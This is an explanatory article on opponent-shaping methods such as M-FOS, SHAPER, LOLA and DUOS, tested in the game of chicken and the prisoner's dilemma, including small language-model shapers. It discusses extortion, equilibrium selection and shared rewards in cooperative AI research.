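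M-FOS came last of the seven entrants in chicken. It went straight and crashed into opponents that would not yield. SHAPER, a related method whose agents act on a memory of past play, did the same and came close to last. Reciprocator, a method that rewards an agent for responding in kind to its opponent, finished first, and the naive learner finished second.

Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER did badly because they had trained only against naive learners and had mainly learned to exploit them. In the 2022 tournament, M-FOS had trained against each method it faced. The new result therefore doesn't contradict the old scores, but it shows that a policy learned against opponents who yield can fail badly against opponents who don't.

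M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves. This M-FOS was not trained with the schedule Lu and colleagues used for self-play, which gradually shifted from naive opponents to other M-FOS agents. That schedule may have kept the original pairs from crashing, although the payoffs and match lengths also differed. Lee and colleagues trained a version of M-FOS with the schedule, but they tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma and in Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid.

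LOLA did not repeat its catastrophic result. When it played itself, a version that estimates its opponent's policy from observed moves scored about halfway between the worst and best entrants. However, the penalty for crashing is so small in this game that it is a poor test of whether LOLA would still lock itself into going straight under the original payoffs.

The tournament's new method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating policies from an agent's experience. A variant that trained only against itself reached mutual swerving in chicken within 12 matches. With these payoffs, the scores can show mutual swerving, because two agents that both swerve earn 6 points in total, while a winner and a loser earn 5. But during training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both players' payoffs. This gave the variant a direct incentive not to win at its partner's expense, which the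 M-FOS agents of 2022 did not have.

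## What does chicken add to research on cooperative AI?

Chicken adds a case in which moving to mutual cooperation would not benefit both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma that Hutter used, two naive learners end up defecting and get 10 points each. Mutual cooperation would give them 30 each, so a shaping agent can steer its opponent toward an outcome that is better for both. In his version of chicken, naive learners end up as a winner and a loser, and the winner has no incentive to switch to mutual swerving because it would lose 10 points.

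The main argument for testing agents on chicken as well as the prisoner's dilemma is that chicken tests equilibrium selection, because the two sides want different outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma tests whether agents can sustain a gain that they share.

Repetition blurs this distinction because the iterated prisoner's dilemma also has many equilibria, some of which favor one player. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS scored −0.71 in that game against a learner that always found the best response to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS did this by extortion, answering defection with defection and usually, but not always, answering cooperation with cooperation. A player who gives in to extortion in the prisoner's dilemma still does better, in theory, than under mutual defection, whereas the loser in chicken gets only what always swerving would have guaranteed.

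### Agents that can predict each other

Hutter's experiments are the most direct evidence for the contrast, because the same learners played both games. The agents play one round between updates, but each can predict the other's move and respond to the prediction. Four probabilities define a policy in chicken:

- how often the agent predicts its opponent at all
- how often it swerves when it makes no prediction
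- how often it swerves after predicting a swerve
- how often it swerves after predicting that the opponent will go straight

At least 0.1% of the time, each agent must move without predicting the other, so that two agents cannot predict each other's predictions forever. The agents learned for 1,000 steps with the exact form of LOLA or SOS, and Hutter ran each match-up 100 times from slightly different starting policies.

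In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents cooperated almost every time if each assumed that its opponent learned about three times as fast as it did. They learned to cooperate when they predicted cooperation, and to defect often enough when they predicted defection to deter it. Even in this game, the agents could take on different roles. When both assumed the true learning rate, one of them defected on some of the rare occasions when it moved without predicting. Their final payoffs differed only slightly, at 29.19 and 28.74.

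Predicting the opponent makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken an agent can win by going straight without predicting the opponent's move. Copying the predicted move fails in chicken because the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. One SOS agent that assumed its opponent learned quickly moved toward the policy of always going straight, and its opponent learned to swerve. Hutter likens this strategy to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

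The linear approximations of LOLA and SOS did worse. If both agents assumed that the other learned very fast, they could crash. The safeguards in SOS did not prevent this, because SOS will not oppose the direction of LookAhead. When both players are going straight, a naive learner would begin to swerve, but LookAhead predicts that the opponent will swerve and so may hold its course. The results of the exact version of SOS never differed significantly from those of naive learning, where one player wins and the other loses.

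Mutual swerving became more common when Hutter replaced prediction with an endlessly repeated game, in which each round counted 0.99 times as much as the one before. This held over a wide range of assumed learning rates. Hutter does not isolate the cause, but he lists several ways the repeated game differs: a player's policy can depend on its own last move as well as the opponent's, both players react to the same history, and players receive a payoff in every round. The result may also depend on his payoffs, which make mutual swerving the best outcome for the pair.

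### The game between principals

Hutter also treated the choice of learning agent as a game between two principals, the people or organisations that deploy the agents. Each principal picks its agent's learning method and the learning rate that the agent assumes its opponent has. The agents train for 1,000 steps, and each principal then receives its agent's payoff from one final round.

The table gives the average payoffs for LOLA agents in chicken. All the agents actually learn at a rate of 1.

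| Rate assumed by own agent | Rival assumes 1 | Rival assumes 3 | Rival assumes 10 | Rival assumes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An assumed rate of 3 is the best choice, or close to it, against every rival in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that assume 3 get 29.8 each, almost the full 30 for mutual cooperation. Other choices do little harm there, since all but one of the 16 pairings yield more than 27, so each principal can look after its own interests and the agents will still cooperate.

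In chicken, the same choice benefits one principal at the other's expense. If both principals start at 1 and one switches to 3, that principal's payoff rises from 22.5 to 33.0 and the other's falls from 22.5 to 9.8. If both switch, they each get 21.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 20 that naive learners average.

The scores behind that average also vary widely between runs. Its margin of error is 3.75 points, compared with 0.40 for the matching pair in the prisoner's dilemma. If every run had given one player 40 points and the other 0, the margin would be about 4. Hutter reports that mutual swerving is the most likely outcome for two LOLA agents at some intermediate rates, but the most likely of four outcomes can still occur in fewer than half of runs. A principal who submits the best agent therefore faces something close to a random draw between 40 points and 0.

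The principals at least have no reason to keep raising the assumed rate, because agents that assume a rate of 10 or 30 lose almost everything to agents that assume 1 or 3. Hutter's explanation is that an agent looking too far ahead relies on a bad forecast, namely that the opponent will continue along its current slope.

Principals will not necessarily choose a method that does well in self-play. In the tandem bicycle game, two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but LOLA exploits SOS and is the better choice against either. Choosing between the two methods is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for the principals. Hutter's comparison covers only LOLA and SOS, so it does not show what principals would do if they could submit a long-horizon shaper such as M-FOS.

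### Language models that shape their opponents

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested long-horizon shaping with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each gave its move as a single letter.

Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive model received the previous round's moves and updated after every episode. The shaper also received a running count of outcomes across the trial and, like M-FOS, updated only when the trial ended.

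Over five training runs, the shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01, close to the payoffs of 3 for winning and 1 for yielding. Two naive models averaged 2.00 each. Early in training, the shaper began swerving much less often, which pushed the opponent into yielding. Shaping changed who won but left the pair's combined payoff at about 4.

The same method had different effects in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it raised the combined payoff from 2.00 to 4.06, although the shaper took 3.96 of that. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Like chicken, this game has two stable outcomes, but both players prefer the stag. Shaping raised each player's payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. A choice between equilibria is therefore not enough to make shaping exploitative; in chicken, the players also want different equilibria.

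The shaper did almost as well against opponents that initially swerved rarely as against those that swerved often. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the initial swerve rate by changing the letters that stood for the moves. The shaper averaged 3.00 against opponents that initially swerved about 75% of the time, 2.99 at 50% and 2.95 at 25%. In the control experiment, an opponent with the same letters as the 50% one beat a better-informed naive learner in every run, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success.

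Mutual swerving did appear when the researchers reversed the order in which the prompt listed the moves, with both models swerving about 99% of the time at first. The researchers added a training bonus for trying both moves, and the shaper's average reached 2.77. In one of the five runs, however, both models kept swerving because the shaper never explored going straight enough to learn that it would increase its payoff.

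The study doesn't match two shapers against each other in the main experiments or the appendix, so it shows that one language model can push another into yielding, but not what happens when both push. Garcia Segura and colleagues also list as limits their use of one small model, two-move games and fixed one-letter replies. The restriction on replies matters a good deal in chicken because players who can talk could announce a commitment or agree to take turns.

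### Cooperation, extortion and shared rewards

The Cooperative AI Foundation's article makes a broader case for M-FOS. Shaping agents pursue only their own payoffs, but they can make cooperation worthwhile for others by responding to their actions. The same ability lets them extort weaker learners. The article cites an estimate by Milinski that extortion can spread to only about 40% of a human population, because extortioners defect against each other. According to the article, this limit does not apply to M-FOS because it cooperates in self-play. The article also suggests that M-FOS, if stable, could be a candidate for an industry standard, such as those emerging in autonomous driving.

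Cooperation between M-FOS agents in self-play is well supported only in the prisoner's dilemma, where Lu and colleagues plotted 32 final policies and most were close to tit-for-tat. In chicken, one agent apparently often wins. Two copies of tit-for-tat can cooperate, but two identical drivers meeting once cannot reliably play opposite moves unless something distinguishes them. A driving standard built on M-FOS would need a rule about who gives way, as human traffic does.

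The article's remedy for extortion between learners is a shared reward, the average payoff of both players. M-FOS agents that maximised this reward brought every tested opponent to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The remedy would help much less in Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, because an agent that always goes straight against a yielding opponent already earns the highest possible shared reward.

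With Hutter's payoffs, a shared reward does favour mutual swerving, but a naive opponent makes it hard to reach in one-round play. If the shaper always swerves, the opponent learns to go straight, and the average is 20. To keep the opponent swerving, the shaper has to go straight slightly more than 25% of the time. The average is then about

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5,

which is the best that any fixed policy can do. The shaper itself gets 32.5 and the opponent 22.5. An agent that values both payoffs equally would therefore still come out ahead. In repeated play, it could respond to the opponent's moves instead and might get closer to 30 each.

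Garcia Segura and colleagues found a related problem in the prisoner's dilemma: rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs created an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated while its opponent defected. When they instead doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, every run ended in mutual cooperation. They did not try a prosocial reward in chicken. The DUOS variant that reached mutual swerving in 2026 trained on the average payoff, but only against itself, so that result does not show how a prosocial shaper would fare against a selfish learner.

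The Cooperative AI Foundation discusses "disciplining", in which people accept a loss to punish an extortioner, and asks when learning algorithms would do the same. In chicken, disciplining an aggressive driver means refusing to yield and accepting a crash.

### Chicken in later shaping research

Lee and colleagues entered a version of DUOS in the 2026 tournament that had learned its update rule only in the prisoner's dilemma. It did not yield to M-FOS or SHAPER and mostly crashed into them, but it still finished third of seven, with 1.52 points per round. In a smaller tournament without SHAPER, it scored 1.81, while a rule trained on chicken scored 2.11.

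Lessons from the prisoner's dilemma only partly carried over to chicken. One plausible reason is that defecting against a defector raises a player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but lowers it in chicken. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The tournament also tested SHAPER on chicken, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) had not done when they introduced the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They used the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Coin Game and versions of the first two in which agents move around a grid. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive opponent 21.5, while two naive learners playing each other earned 5.6 each.

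Khan and colleagues conclude from results like these that shaping tends to produce more prosocial solutions than naive learning. Chicken limits this conclusion, because shaping cannot raise the players' combined payoff when naive learners already avoid crashes and all other outcomes have the same total payoff.

Shapers can also do badly against each other in games other than chicken. In the same grid game, two SHAPER agents earned about 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents about 16.3 each, but when SHAPER met M-FOS, they earned 7.3 and 5.1. All these agents had trained against naive learners, and Lee and colleagues attribute the crashes in their chicken tournament to the same kind of training. Poor results between shapers are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of an equilibrium selection problem, because unfamiliar opponents can also cause them.

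Lee and colleagues excluded two newer methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, from the 2026 tournament because their own versions failed to reproduce the published results. Under Advantage Alignment, an agent gives extra weight to moves that help the other players if it has recently done better than expected, and to moves that hurt them if it has done worse. In chicken, this could lead to turn-taking, with the winner of the last round swerving and the loser going straight. It could also cause a crash if both players had recently done badly.

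Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a climate simulation instead. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. The researchers identify social dilemmas by the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. A ratio above 1 means self-interested play can leave the group worse off. The original simulation had a ratio close to 1, so the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective to create a social dilemma.

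By this measure, some versions of chicken hardly count as a dilemma. The ratio is 3 in one round of the prisoner's dilemma that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, but only 1.08 in their chicken, where the excess over 1 comes from occasional crashes in the mixed equilibrium. Hutter's chicken has a ratio of 1.5 because one-sided outcomes have a lower total payoff than mutual swerving. Researchers who select games by this ratio will tend to pass over games where the players' main problem is dividing a fixed total.

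For the climate simulation, Duque and colleagues mainly report total market wealth, total spending on climate risk, and the final level of that risk. Advantage Alignment achieved the highest total wealth. None of these measures shows how the companies divided the cost, although each would profit from leaving it to the others.
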